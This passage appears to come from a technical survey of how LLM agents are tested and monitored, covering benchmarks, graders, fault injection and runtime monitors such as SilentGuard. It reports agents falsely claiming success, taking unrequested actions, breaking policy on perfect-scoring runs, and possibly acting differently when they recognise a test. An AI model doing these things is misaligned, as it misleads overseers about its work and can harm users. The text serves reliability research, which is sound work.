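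One task involved a database with several copies. When a user deletes an entry, the database keeps a marker so that a copy that missed the deletion can't restore the entry. The agent's program ignored these markers in one situation, and a deleted entry came back. In its final message, the agent correctly reported that "all 14 end-to-end tests pass", but none of those tests included a copy that had missed a deletion. In another task, a program's output was supposed to stay the same however the program divided up its work. The agent ran the program 100 times and got identical output, but every run had divided the work in the same way.

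Turing has a commercial interest in showing that agents need outside evaluation, and Park chose the hardest tasks, so the failure rates don't describe everyday work. The two examples are still good evidence because anyone can see which condition the tests left out.

Asking agents to write more tests may not help much either. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) tested four models on 500 software problems, with instructions that encouraged or discouraged writing new test files. The number of problems each model solved changed by at most 13, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In ordinary runs, GPT-5.2 wrote test files for only 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The test files contained more statements that print a value than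 statements that check one, so the agents seem to have used the files largely to see what their code was doing.

Tests based on faulty code can make the fault harder to remove. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) put small faults into 145 past changes to three Python libraries, keeping only faults that the libraries' own tests missed. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the faulty version and had it write tests. Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of the generated tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. In one case the fault made an ordinary call raise an error, and the model wrote a test that required the error. A programmer who later fixes such a fault will see a test fail and may think the fix is wrong.

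Test generators usually keep only tests that pass on the current code, so they discard the tests that reveal a fault. A stronger model might write more tests that reveal faults, but this rule would still discard them.

In two of the three libraries, about two-thirds of the tests passed on both the faulty and the correct code. This can happen when the input is too simple. A function that should reverse a list but does nothing will pass a test in which the list is a palindrome. It helps to choose an input for which the likely mistake would change the result, and to take the expected result from the requirements instead of the code. The database task's requirements mentioned the deletion markers, so a test based on those requirements could have caught the error.

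### What unit tests do catch

Unit tests work well when the right output depends only on the input. autoMate's adapter turned a request to scroll 200 pixels into a system value of 500, and a few lines of test code could have caught the error without running a model. Such a test needs almost no compute and gives the same result every time, so a failure points directly to the faulty code.

Many agent projects have too few of these tests. In the ten agents that Xiong and colleagues examined, existing tests ran an average of 44% of the lines of harness code that depend on the model's output. Kimi Code, which has reusable helpers for building realistic model responses, reached 93%, so higher coverage is possible. The researchers then had a model write more tests, guided by rules about how the parts of a harness fit together. These tests exposed 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. On a separate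 set of 250 past bugs, they caught 43, while the best general-purpose test generator caught two. Some test suites therefore stay green because tests are missing, not because unit tests can't catch the bugs.

Unit tests also keep a known failure from coming back. After the false alarm in Northfield, the town could make `send_alert` check the exercise calendar and add this test:

```python
def test_no_alert_during_listed_exercise():
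    alerts.network = FakeNetwork({"Northfield": 18412})
    alerts.calendar = FakeCalendar(exercises=["Northfield"])

    result = alerts.send_alert("structure_fire", "Northfield", "evacuate")

    assert result["isError"] is True
    assert alerts.network.phones_reached == 0
```

If a later change removes the calendar lookup, this test will fail. It won't help with a drill that nobody has put on the calendar. A real fire could break out during a drill, so the error should send the decision to the duty officer.

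Fixing a mistake in one place may not keep it from appearing elsewhere. Wu's team repaired a program that used a code library without loading it, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight other programs. Wu found that mistakes stopped recurring once the team had a check that searched the whole repository for them, but the study was too short to show that they had stopped for good.

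### Breaking the system on purpose

If a check never fails, the system may be healthy or the check may not work. Engineers can find out which by introducing the fault that the check should catch. In Northfield, they would remove the calendar lookup from `send_alert` and run the new test. If the test still passes, it is broken.

Wu calls this sabotage validation and requires it for every new check. One new check stayed green after the deliberate fault. The program that ran the checks looked for their code in one field of a configuration file, but 67 checks had it in another. All 67 had been running empty code, and passing, for months. Other checks searched the repository for a required phrase and found it in their own source code, so they could never fail.

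Mutation testing automates the same idea. A program makes many small changes to the code, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than", and runs the tests after each one. The mutation score is the share of changes that make a test fail. For harness code that depends on the model's output, Xiong and colleagues measured an average score of 33.6%, so the tests missed about two-thirds of the changes. Often no test ran the changed code. In other cases a test ran it but didn't check the affected result, so the number of lines that tests run can overstate how many faults they would catch.

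Deliberately introducing faults tests only for dangers that someone has thought of. Wu's team tried 16 ways of damaging the system, ten based on past incidents and six on suspected blind spots. The checks caught all 16 only after the team added new checks for the blind spots it found.

Engineers should do this on a copy of the system, with mocks replacing anything that reaches the public. If they removed the calendar lookup from Northfield's live alert service to see whether the test fails, the service could send another evacuation order to 18,412 phones during the next exercise.

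## Tests that check the outcome

A whole-task test lets the agent choose which call to make, whereas in the unit test of `send_alert` the test's author chose it. Engineers put the agent in a simulated world, give it a task, let it run until it stops, and compare the final state with the state the right actions would have produced. For the Northfield exercise, they would give the agent the radio transcript, connect `send_alert` to a simulated phone network, and count the phones it reached. The right number is zero, so an agent that ordered an evacuation would fail even though its call ran without an error.

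Whoever writes the test also creates its simulated environment, so the test can judge an action using facts that never appear in the call, such as whether there is really a fire.

### Comparing the final database

The best-known tests of this kind are in the tau-bench family, from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version, which has a shop and an airline. Each has a database of invented customers, tools that read or change it, and a written policy for the agent to follow. A second language model plays the customer.

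In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. She will settle for whichever saves more if she can't do both, and she wants to know both savings. The agent may word its messages and look things up however it likes. To pass, it must make exactly one change to the database, the return of the water bottle, and its messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score is

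*r* = *r*<sub>action</sub> × *r*<sub>output</sub>

where the first factor is 1 if the final database matches the right one, the second is 1 if the messages contain the required information, and each is otherwise 0.

Comparing the whole database also catches actions that nobody asked for. According to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, many models carry out the expected actions correctly and then add others that seem helpful, such as filing a fraud dispute as well as ordering a replacement card. A test that checked only for the replacement card would pass such a run. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, reports differences field by field, which makes it easier to see what went wrong. It looks for wrong end states that a tool could report as successes, such as a duplicate support ticket, a wrong start date on an insurance change, or a group booking that the agent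 only partly updated.

The comparison is reliable only if the answer key is correct. Princeton University's *Benchmark*, a cleaned version of the airline tasks, keeps 26 of the original 50. The rest had faults such as wrong passenger details, or answer keys that included cancellations the policy forbids, so that an agent that obeyed the policy would have failed. Sierra has since added corrections from the benchmark's users to its own version.

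### What the agent reports

A database check does not rely on the agent's own judgment of whether it succeeded. A developer illustrated why this matters in a small experiment with browser agents, running Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b 20 times each on each of four tasks, for a total of 160 runs. After each run, a program checked the page against a success condition that the agent had never seen.

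In 91 of the 160 runs, the agent failed but reported success. It never reported a failure, although another five runs reached the step limit without any conclusion. There were 38 false reports in the 40 runs of a counting task and none in the 40 login runs.

In earlier runs, a Llama model failed the login task. It logged in, correctly took the "Logout" link as proof of success, and then clicked the link. Its final report cited the "Login" link, which had reappeared, as evidence of a successful login.

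Agents can report a failure when it is obvious. When the developer ended the browser session halfway through the login task, Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. One person ran the experiment with modest models, so its failure rates don't carry over to other agents. But the pattern matches what Singh and colleagues found with scientific databases.

### Success on every attempt

An agent that handles a refund correctly on Monday may get the same refund wrong on Tuesday. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a score called pass^*k*, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of *k* independent attempts at a task. If it succeeds on *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate for that task is

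pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. For an agent that succeeds on six of eight attempts, pass^1 is 75%, but pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. An older score with a confusingly similar name, pass@*k*, requires only one success in *k* attempts. The same agent has a pass@4 of 100%, since any four attempts include at least two successes. That score suits a programmer who can test several solutions and keep one that works. An alert service can't take back its first three evacuation orders.

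In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. The best models now routinely exceed 80% on a single attempt in the older domains, so Sierra has built harder ones. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simulated bank with about 700 interlinked documents. Each task requires information from an average of 18.6 documents, and doing the steps in the wrong order leaves the database in the wrong final state.

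| Best model on the bank tasks | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| March 2026: GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| May 2026: GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |

More capable models have come out since May, so the best score today is probably higher.

Comparing the two columns shows how consistently an agent fails the same tasks. If GPT-5.5 had a 37.4% chance of passing each task, its pass^4 would be 0.374⁴, or about 2%. If it always passed some tasks and always failed the rest, its pass^4 would equal its pass^1. Its actual pass^4 is between these values, so it fails some tasks consistently and others only on some runs. Engineers can find the consistent failures with a few attempts per task, but they need many more to find the others.

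### Right results that break the rules

Yao and colleagues acknowledged that a run with a perfect score may still be improper. The shop's policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before a return. If the agent doesn't ask for it but the customer did want the return, the final database is still correct and the run gets a perfect score.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such cases by having GPT-5 review the full traces of three agents. A success counted only if the agent's actions followed the policy, its statements about the policy and the data were accurate, its claims matched its actions, and it respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. Between 27% and 78% of successes failed at least one of these conditions, depending on the model and domain. The results for the shop were:

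| Model | Success | Success without violations | pass^4 | pass^4 without violations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |

Mistral's model ranks above Kimi on the ordinary score but below it on the stricter one. The researchers read all 131 flagged airline successes and agreed with the reviewing model on 94% to 95%, so most of the violations are real. The violations vary widely in importance, but the stricter score counts a misstated rule the same as a forbidden action. Forbidden actions made up only 35% of the violations in GPT-5's airline runs.

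The rate of hidden violations a study finds depends heavily on which rules it checks. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) checked many procedural steps and found at least one violation in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) checked 1,368 shop trials for only two rules that the benchmark doesn't score. In 17 trials, the agent opened product information before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those received full marks. In three more, the agent changed an address at a forbidden stage, and all three received full marks.

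Some violations show up in the final state. *NOMOS* (2026) points out that an airline agent that cancels an ineligible booking leaves the database in the wrong state, so the ordinary score counts the run as a failure. The violations it misses mostly concern the order of actions, permission and what the agent told the customer.

To catch those, a test has to read the trace as well as the final state. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) combines the two in a score it calls valid success:

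*S*<sup>v</sup> = *S* × 1[*ν* = 0]

*S* is 1 if the final result is right, and *ν* counts the forbidden changes that took effect during the run, excluding requests the system rejected. The last factor is 1 if *ν* is 0, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose Northfield's rules require the duty officer's approval for any evacuation order. If the agent orders an evacuation for a real fire without asking, the correct message reaches the right phones and the database check passes. The run would still fail on a valid-success score. This is useful because ordering an evacuation without approval during an exercise would empty the district.

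### One wrong argument

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested how far the damage spreads when a valid call contains a wrong value. Agents used simulated weather, calendar and medical tools to answer requests. Each agent did each task twice, once normally and once with its first tool call altered. To alter the call, the harness replaced one argument with a wrong value that still fitted the schema, such as Manchester for London, another patient's identifier, or a date 180 days off. The agent then carried on with the result of the altered call.

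A program then graded every run. It checked whether the agent had called the right tools with the right arguments, whether the final state was right, and whether the values in the answer came from the right tool results. The program could work out which results the agent should have seen because the simulated tools always return the same result for the same call, except for the calendar, which it handled separately.

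Across 1,085 pairs of runs and seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% without the change to 74.5% with it. Agents got 516 tasks right without the change, but got 286 of those wrong with it. In 157 of those 286 failures, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument.

The average understates the effect because many of the altered calls never ran or ran alongside calls that failed. In 376 pairs, the run with the altered argument executed at least one call and had no calls fail validation. The error rate in these pairs rose by 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. Because the pairs were selected by what happened after the alteration, this increase describes those runs but is not a clean estimate of the alteration's causal effect.

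The harness changed the argument after the agent had written it, so the agent's own argument was usually right. This makes the experiment resemble an adapter fault, like autoMate's scrolling error. It measures how rarely agents notice and repair a wrong call, not how often they make one.

### Why other graders missed the effect

Gurram also graded the same pairs in ways that are common in tests of agents. The figures are the rise in the error rate, in percentage points:

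| Grader | All 1,085 pairs | 376 pairs where the altered run had no failed calls |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strict check of the trace | +22.0 | +44.7 |
| Majority vote of three models | +2.5 | +9.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | +4.6 | +13.6 |
| Text matching | −3.2 | −9.6 |

The three models voting together detected almost none of the damage, and text matching scored the altered runs slightly higher than the normal ones.

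The main reason is that these graders had no correct answer to compare with. The benchmark's reference texts describe the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", but don't give the temperature. A grader that reads only this description and the agent's answer can't check whether the temperature is for Mumbai, for another city, or made up. Without a correct answer to check against, the voting models marked most answers wrong, including 67.2% of those from the normal runs, so there were few answers that the altered argument could turn from right to wrong.

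Text matching made the opposite error and accepted wrong answers. An answer could pass just by containing one of the first few long words of the reference answer. Any answer that mentions the weather or Mumbai passes this test, even if it gives the wrong temperature.

On the same 306 traces, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% by text matching and 5.6% by the strict check. In 94% of these traces, the model had not run any tool. It wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same response, and the harness took the answer and discarded the call. The answers still mentioned the right city or event, so they passed text matching.

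This model also looked robust, since altering the first argument raised its error rate by only 0.6 points. The increase was small because in 165 of the 175 runs meant to have an altered argument, the model executed no call that could be altered. A test that counts only the harm from bad calls will therefore give a good score to an agent that never acts.

Human graders had the same trouble as the models. Three people labelled 100 traces and agreed closely, but they too saw only the descriptions. Gurram examined the 18 cases where the graders' majority disagreed with the strict check. The recomputed tool results supported the check in 16 cases and the graders in none, and two were unclear. Agreement among graders or agents is poor evidence when they all lack the same fact.

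The experiment shows that a grader needs the right answer or a way to work it out. A stored answer may not be enough, since the benchmark's own answer keys contradicted the request in 360 of 945 tasks, and Gurram had to derive the right calls from the wording of each request. The experiment doesn't show that language models are bad graders in general. With other prompts and models, agreement with the human labels ranged from slight to substantial, and a model that could see the right tool results might do well.

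The exact numbers warrant caution. The seven models, which include GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, are old by the standards of late 2026. The harness gave them the tools' names and descriptions but not their schemas, so the models often got the argument names wrong. When Gurram included the schemas, GPT-4o mini's accuracy in normal runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. Gurram also ran each task only once per condition and altered only the first call. The closest tests on newer models alter what the tool returns instead of the agent's arguments.

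### Planting faults in tool results

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a workbench that runs an agent once with its real tools and records every result. It then reruns the agent on the recorded results with only one changed, so the developer can see where the two runs diverge. After trying a fix, the developer can repeat the run with the same fault.

The workbench comes with 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve kinds of fault. When the fault was visible (a timeout, server error, refused permission or changed field name), five agents passed 92% of scenarios on average. When a tool returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data with no error, they passed 47.5%. This was the weakest group for every agent, including the best one, which passed 105 of the 120 scenarios.

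In one scenario, a user asks for the most recent population of India. The altered tool result gives 1.21 billion, from the 2011 census, instead of the current figure of about 1.43 billion. The result includes the year, but three of the five agents presented the old figure as current. The other two gave the 2024 figure.

Mazumder and Lia also tried fixes on the weakest agent, which ran Llama 3.3. Retries raised its score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10, while its score on stale data went from 4 to 3. This agrees with the earlier experiments on retries. Mazumder and Lia wrote the silent-fault scenarios themselves and call the findings a hypothesis, so the proportions may differ for other tools.

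ToolMaze, the benchmark that Dip and colleagues used to test retries, covers longer tasks and newer models. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe building it from 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault. A fault can be visible or silent, and can affect one call or every call. To recover, an agent may need to retry, switch to another tool, or stop when no working route exists, so a test of this kind has to accept a sensible refusal as a correct outcome.

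Nine models recovered from visible faults much more often than from silent ones. These averages come from runs in which the prompt had already warned the agent that tools might fail:

| Duration of the fault | Visible | Silent |
|---|---:|---:|
| One call | 81.4% | 27.7% |
| Every call | 38.1% | 17.6% |

The average gap is 37 points. It is smaller for lasting faults mainly because agents struggle with those even when they are visible.

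The warning helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 6.75% of tasks with a brief silent fault when it had no warning and 43.25% when it had one, still well short of the roughly 70% it completed with no fault. Larger models may not close the gap quickly. Among six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point gain in ordinary task success but only a 4.9-point gain in recovery, though six models from different developers are weak evidence for a trend.

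### A paired test for the alert agent

None of these benchmarks tests whether an agent can tell an exercise from a live event. A test for the Northfield agent could use pairs of transcripts that differ only in their opening line. One transcript would open with the exercise marker, "All units, this is an exercise," and the other with a neutral line of similar length, such as "All units, switch to channel four."

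```python
EXERCISE = "All units, this is an exercise."
LIVE = "All units, switch to channel four."

def alerts_after(opening):
    town = SimulatedTown(transcript=[opening] + FIRE_TRAFFIC)
    run_agent(town)
    return town.alerts_sent

def passes_pair():
    return (
        alerts_after(EXERCISE) == []
        and alerts_after(LIVE)
        == [("structure_fire", "Northfield", "evacuate")]
    )
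```

The function returns true only if the agent sends no alert in the exercise and exactly one correct alert in the fire. Scoring both halves together matters because an agent can do perfectly on either half without reading the marker:

| Agent | Exercises right | Fires right | Average | Both halves right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always alerts | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Never alerts | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
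| Alerts at random, half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Reads the marker, with 5% errors | 95% | 95% | 95% | 90% |

An agent that ignores the marker and alerts with probability *p* gets both halves right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. If a team tested only exercises, an agent that never sent an alert would pass every test.

ToolFailBench shows that this can happen with real models. It has 750 tasks that require a tool and 250 that don't. On the tasks that don't, Llama 3.1 70B scored 8.91% because it called tools whether or not it needed them, while the similarly sized Qwen2.5 72B scored 98%. Testing only on the tasks that require a tool would have missed most of that difference.

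The agent might also learn to react to the word "exercise" without understanding it. Some pairs should use the word in the live half, as in "The exercise is cancelled, we have a real fire." Others should move the marker to a separate field, or place it ten minutes before the smoke so the agent has to keep it in a summary.

The test also needs transcripts whose marker is missing, as may have happened in Frederick. No agent can work out the right answer from these, so the test should count asking the duty officer as correct. In the ordinary pairs, where the marker is clear, asking should not earn full marks. Otherwise an agent that asked about every fire would get a perfect score, even though residents would have to wait for a reply each time.

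Both halves of the simulation are exercises, and some models look for signs that they are being tested. An agent that recognizes the live half as a test may behave differently in a real fire. Better scoring can't remove this weakness, but engineers can reduce the risk by giving the agent the same tools, prompts and formats as in real use and replacing the phone network where the agent can't see the change. They also need to confirm that the replacement works, so that the test can't reach real people as Anthropic's cybersecurity tests reached real companies.

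### How many runs are enough

Suppose the agent passes 100 exercises without a false alert. Its true failure rate could still be well above zero. If it fails with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Statisticians commonly rule out any rate that would have produced such a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

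*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is known as the rule of three.

| Runs with no failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---:|---:|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of getting through 100 runs without a failure. If one failure occurs, the team needs about 4,700 runs in total to rule out the same rate.

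These numbers apply to each half of the paired test separately, so the team needs 3,000 exercises to bound the rate of false alerts and 3,000 fires to bound the rate of missed alerts. At five minutes a run, that is 500 hours of simulation, which is feasible on many machines at once but too slow to repeat after every small change to a prompt.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the situations the agent will face. Repeating one transcript 3,000 times shows only how the agent handles that transcript. Suppose a team writes 30 transcripts and runs each 100 times. If the agent's errors depend entirely on the transcript, the team has 30 independent results, not 3,000, and the limit is about 10%.

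The browser experiment shows that a series of tests without failures can be misleading. The Llama agent logged itself out in 34 of 89 runs, with rates between 10% and 60% from one session to the next. After the developer added three links at the top of the page, the agent had no failures in 26 runs. The rule of three would put the failure rate below about 11%, which may be right for that page. But the agent itself had not improved, and another layout could have put the "Logout" link back where it would click. Testing many different transcripts, districts, wordings and marker positions is therefore better than repeating tests on a few.

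A result also applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. A new model, a changed prompt or a different way of summarising the radio traffic can cause errors that the old version never made. The browser developer could not repeat the original test because the company that hosted the Llama model withdrew it partway through the work.

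## Checks made while the agent is running

Tests can't cover every situation an agent will meet, so engineers also monitor the agent while it runs. Ordinary monitoring tracks how many requests fail, how long responses take and which status codes come back, and it alerts an engineer when one of these leaves its normal range. All three would have looked normal during the false alarm in Northfield, because the agent made one call and the alert service returned a 200 in its usual time.

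In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested whether conversation length predicts silent failures in 660 simulated customer-service runs. Failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones in the airline tasks (AUROC 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing) but slightly shorter in the shop tasks (0.46). A limit on length would therefore catch some failures in the airline tasks but flag good runs in the shop tasks.

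Gurram built a monitor from simple rules of this kind. It withholds the agent's answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. It takes about 7 microseconds per run. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent and text matching as the grader, the monitor lowered the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%. Most of that drop came from the number of answers it withheld. It withheld a third of them, and withholding a random third would have lowered the share to 37.1%.

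Under the strict check of the trace, even that small advantage disappeared. The monitor withheld answers on 186 tasks that the strict check could grade. In a separate run without the monitor, the agent got 100 of these tasks wrong, compared with about 130 expected in a random selection of the same size. Some of the gap may be chance, since the same agent can answer differently on two runs. The rule about tool errors also didn't detect the wrong arguments that Gurram planted. The altered calls ran normally, so the rule fired on 3.2% of runs with a planted argument and 3.5% of runs without one.

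Finding a valid but wrong action requires a check on what the call or its result means. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tested methods with and without such a check on tool outputs that were well formed but wrong. Methods without the check let a wrong result through in 13.2% to 17.6% of runs, while a method with it never did. But the faults came from a fixed set of templates, and real faults are more varied.

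### A second model as the monitor

A language model can judge whether a value makes sense, which a schema can't do. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model this way to check a call before it runs. Ordinary code first compares the call with the schema, then a helper model reads the tool's description, the user's task and the arguments. In one example, a stock-price tool accepts any text as its `symbol`, but its description specifies a ticker. The helper rejects "Apple Inc.", and the agent can send "AAPL" instead.

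On a set of simple tool-calling tasks, the helper detected 63% to 71% of such errors, depending on the model, and never rejected a correct argument. The helper can only use the information it receives, so it could detect that a user never named a company, but not that a valid customer identifier belongs to someone else with the same name.

Gecko also lets an agent rehearse a task in simulation. A model generates plausible tool responses and keeps a running description of what has changed, and a judge model compares the outcome with the request. The agent then uses a successful rehearsal as a guide for the real task. This raised GPT-4o's score on a tool-calling benchmark from 76.9% to 84.6%. Rehearsal is attractive for irreversible actions because mistakes in the simulation harm no one, but the simulation is based only on the models' existing assumptions about the world.

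Other monitors use a model to judge whether a whole run succeeded. Advani tried five judge models and five prompting strategies on runs where the agent may have falsely claimed success. No combination exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 on customer-service conversations, and the same judges reached only 0.54 on records of API calls. In the conversations, they relied on confident closing language instead of verified changes to the data. The judge in Naagarajan and Streif's tests labeled 99% of runs as failures, and its probabilities ranked runs no better than chance.

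Model judges are more reliable when they can compare an agent's answer with the known right one, which a monitor on a live system doesn't have. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiments, two model judges agreed closely when they made this comparison (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but only moderately when they classified the agent's behaviour (0.58).

Detectors that use less compute can beat these judges. Advani's classifiers, which used only word frequencies, reached 0.83 on the conversations and 0.95 on the API records. Naagarajan and Streif measured how far the agent's internal activations strayed from those in successful runs. This method scored 0.79 overall but only 0.62 on failures without any tool error. Such detectors work when failed runs differ consistently from successful ones. The Northfield run would be hard for them to detect because, up to the last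 call, it looks like a correct response to a real fire.

A model can do a narrower job well if the evidence is in the text it reads. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) includes a component that prompts a model to review each tool result for hidden problems, such as a 200 response whose body contains "Service under maintenance". Such a review could have helped with the error page that Wu's assistant turned into a platform crisis.

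### Rules taken from the agent's instructions

An agent's instructions usually contain rules that a monitor can enforce. *Willful Disobedience* presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a model to extract these rules. For an airline agent, it found 68 rules about what the agent may tell the customer and 36 about the order of its steps. AgentPex also predicts which tool calls the task needs. It then makes further model calls to compare the recorded run with each set of rules.

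In one run, a customer asked the agent to cancel two duplicate bookings. The agent cancelled the right ones and got full marks on the benchmark, but AgentPex detected that the agent had never fetched the bookings again to confirm the cancellations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet skipped such confirmation 30 times in 140 runs. Another older model, o4-mini, changed accounts seven times without verifying the customer's identity.

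Most of the findings were less serious. Of 723 violations in Claude's runs, 449 were cases where it wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade. An engineer who received all 723 as alerts of equal priority could easily miss a skipped identity check, so a monitor needs to rank rules by how much harm breaking them can cause.

Breaking a rule is also different from failing the task. When AgentPex's score for what the agent told the customer was used to detect failed tasks, it flagged 48% of failed runs at the chosen threshold, with an AUROC of 0.68. The full review takes about nine model calls and 139 seconds per run, so it is better suited to auditing a run afterwards than to deciding on the agent's next call. Ordinary code can check simple rules about order much faster. For example, a harness can block changes to an account until the trace contains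 a successful identity check.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao et al., 2026) takes a related approach with AgentScope, which uses a model to check an agent's behaviour against general rules. One rule is that an action must fit the purpose the agent gave in its previous step. This would catch an agent that planned to look up a booking and cancelled it instead, but not one whose plan was already wrong. The paper uses AgentScope mainly to find out why a run failed. GPT-5.1 on its own identified the cause correctly in only 18.15% of cases.

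### Invariants learned from past results

An invariant can expose a bad result even when no one knows the right one. For instance, no product has a negative price, so a price of −5 must be wrong.

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a monitor that learns invariants from runs without faults. If a field was positive in all samples, and there were at least three, the monitor checks that it stays positive. It also learns which fields a result contains, which values match those in the request, and which dates come before others. On the harder ToolMaze workflows, it flagged 79.6% of silently faulty results and 1.39% of good ones.

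The researchers also tested faults modelled on Wu's incidents, designed by someone who hadn't seen the list of invariants. Detection fell to about 46%. The monitor caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a structured value, such as a number or a category, but only 6 of 27 that corrupted text while leaving it plausible.

When this monitor finds a violation, it leaves the result in place and adds a warning that lists other tools the agent could use. Across four models, the warnings raised the share of faulty tasks that agents completed from 10.9% to 28.1%. The list of tools seems to have caused the improvement, since agents did no better with a warning that lacked the list than with no warning, and restoring the list added 11.4 percentage points.

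Code can also recalculate an agent's stated total from the tool results the agent received, as described in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026). This catches bad arithmetic and invented totals. It would have missed the mistake of the agent that added up half of a sales file, because the total matched the half it received. Dubey concludes that catching a plausible but wrong value requires an outside reference.

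### SilentGuard's count identity

Some invariants follow from logic, so nobody has to learn them from samples. The main one in SilentGuard, Dip and colleagues' system, is that the number of records that match a condition plus the number that don't must equal the total number of records.

Suppose the Northfield fire service has 500 incident records, of which 60 have the type "drill". An agent asks how many drills there were. The harness sends two more queries, one for records that are not drills and one for all records:

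| What the service does | Drills | Not drills | Sum | All records | Check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Applies the filter correctly | 60 | 440 | 500 | 500 | Passes |
| Ignores the filter | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | Fails |
| Also counts five "drilling accident" records as drills | 65 | 435 | 500 | 500 | Passes |

The check detects the ignored filter without being given the right answer, 60. It misses the error in the last row because the service makes the same mistake in both queries, so its answers are still consistent.

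For a request with several conditions, let *A* stand for all but one of them and *C* for the one left out. The general form is

*N*(*A* and *C*) + *N*(*A* and not *C*) = *N*(*A*)

where *N* is the count the service returns. The harness repeats the check for each condition, which takes two extra queries each time.

SilentGuard also has exact checks for other kinds of request. It rejects any parameter that isn't in the API's published list, and it confirms that every record in a filtered list matches the filter. It can also change a filter's value, and if the count stays the same, the service probably ignored the filter.

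In Dip and colleagues' survey of public research APIs, 11 of 15 failed silently, which shows why these checks are useful. They sent each API an unfiltered query, a correct filter, and two or three plausible misspellings of the filter's name. Ten APIs ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count with status 200. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times as many. Of the 14 APIs whose page size they could test, six silently returned fewer records than requested. Three APIs dropped a filter whose value contained a typo.

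### Why a warning is often not enough

In the main experiment, agents had to count how many of 400 catalogue records matched two or three conditions. The researchers built six kinds of silent fault into the catalogue service, and each fault affected every call. The table gives the share of faulty runs that ended in a wrong count:

| Model | No protection | Warning | Warning and permission to abstain | SilentGuard |
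|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven open models, average | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

Even when warned that the count had failed a consistency check, the open models nearly always gave a count. Adding an instruction that let the agent say it couldn't determine the count greatly reduced wrong answers on average, though error rates for individual open models ranged from 0% to 59%. Without the warning, the same instruction had almost no effect (73.3% wrong), so the agents needed both a reason to doubt the count and permission to abstain.

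If a count fails SilentGuard's check twice, the harness removes the number from the result and tells the agent that the count is unverified. The harness rejects any final answer that contains an unverified count. After two rejections, it answers that the count can't be determined. No open model gave a wrong count in more than 4% of runs.

The three GPT-5.6 models were among OpenAI's strongest when the researchers tested them, though newer ones have since come out. Of the three, Sol did best on fault-free tasks but had the highest error rate under silent faults. It also responded best to a warning. Warnings lowered the three models' average accuracy on fault-free tasks from 92.1% to 71.8%. With SilentGuard, their average on those tasks was 98.1%.

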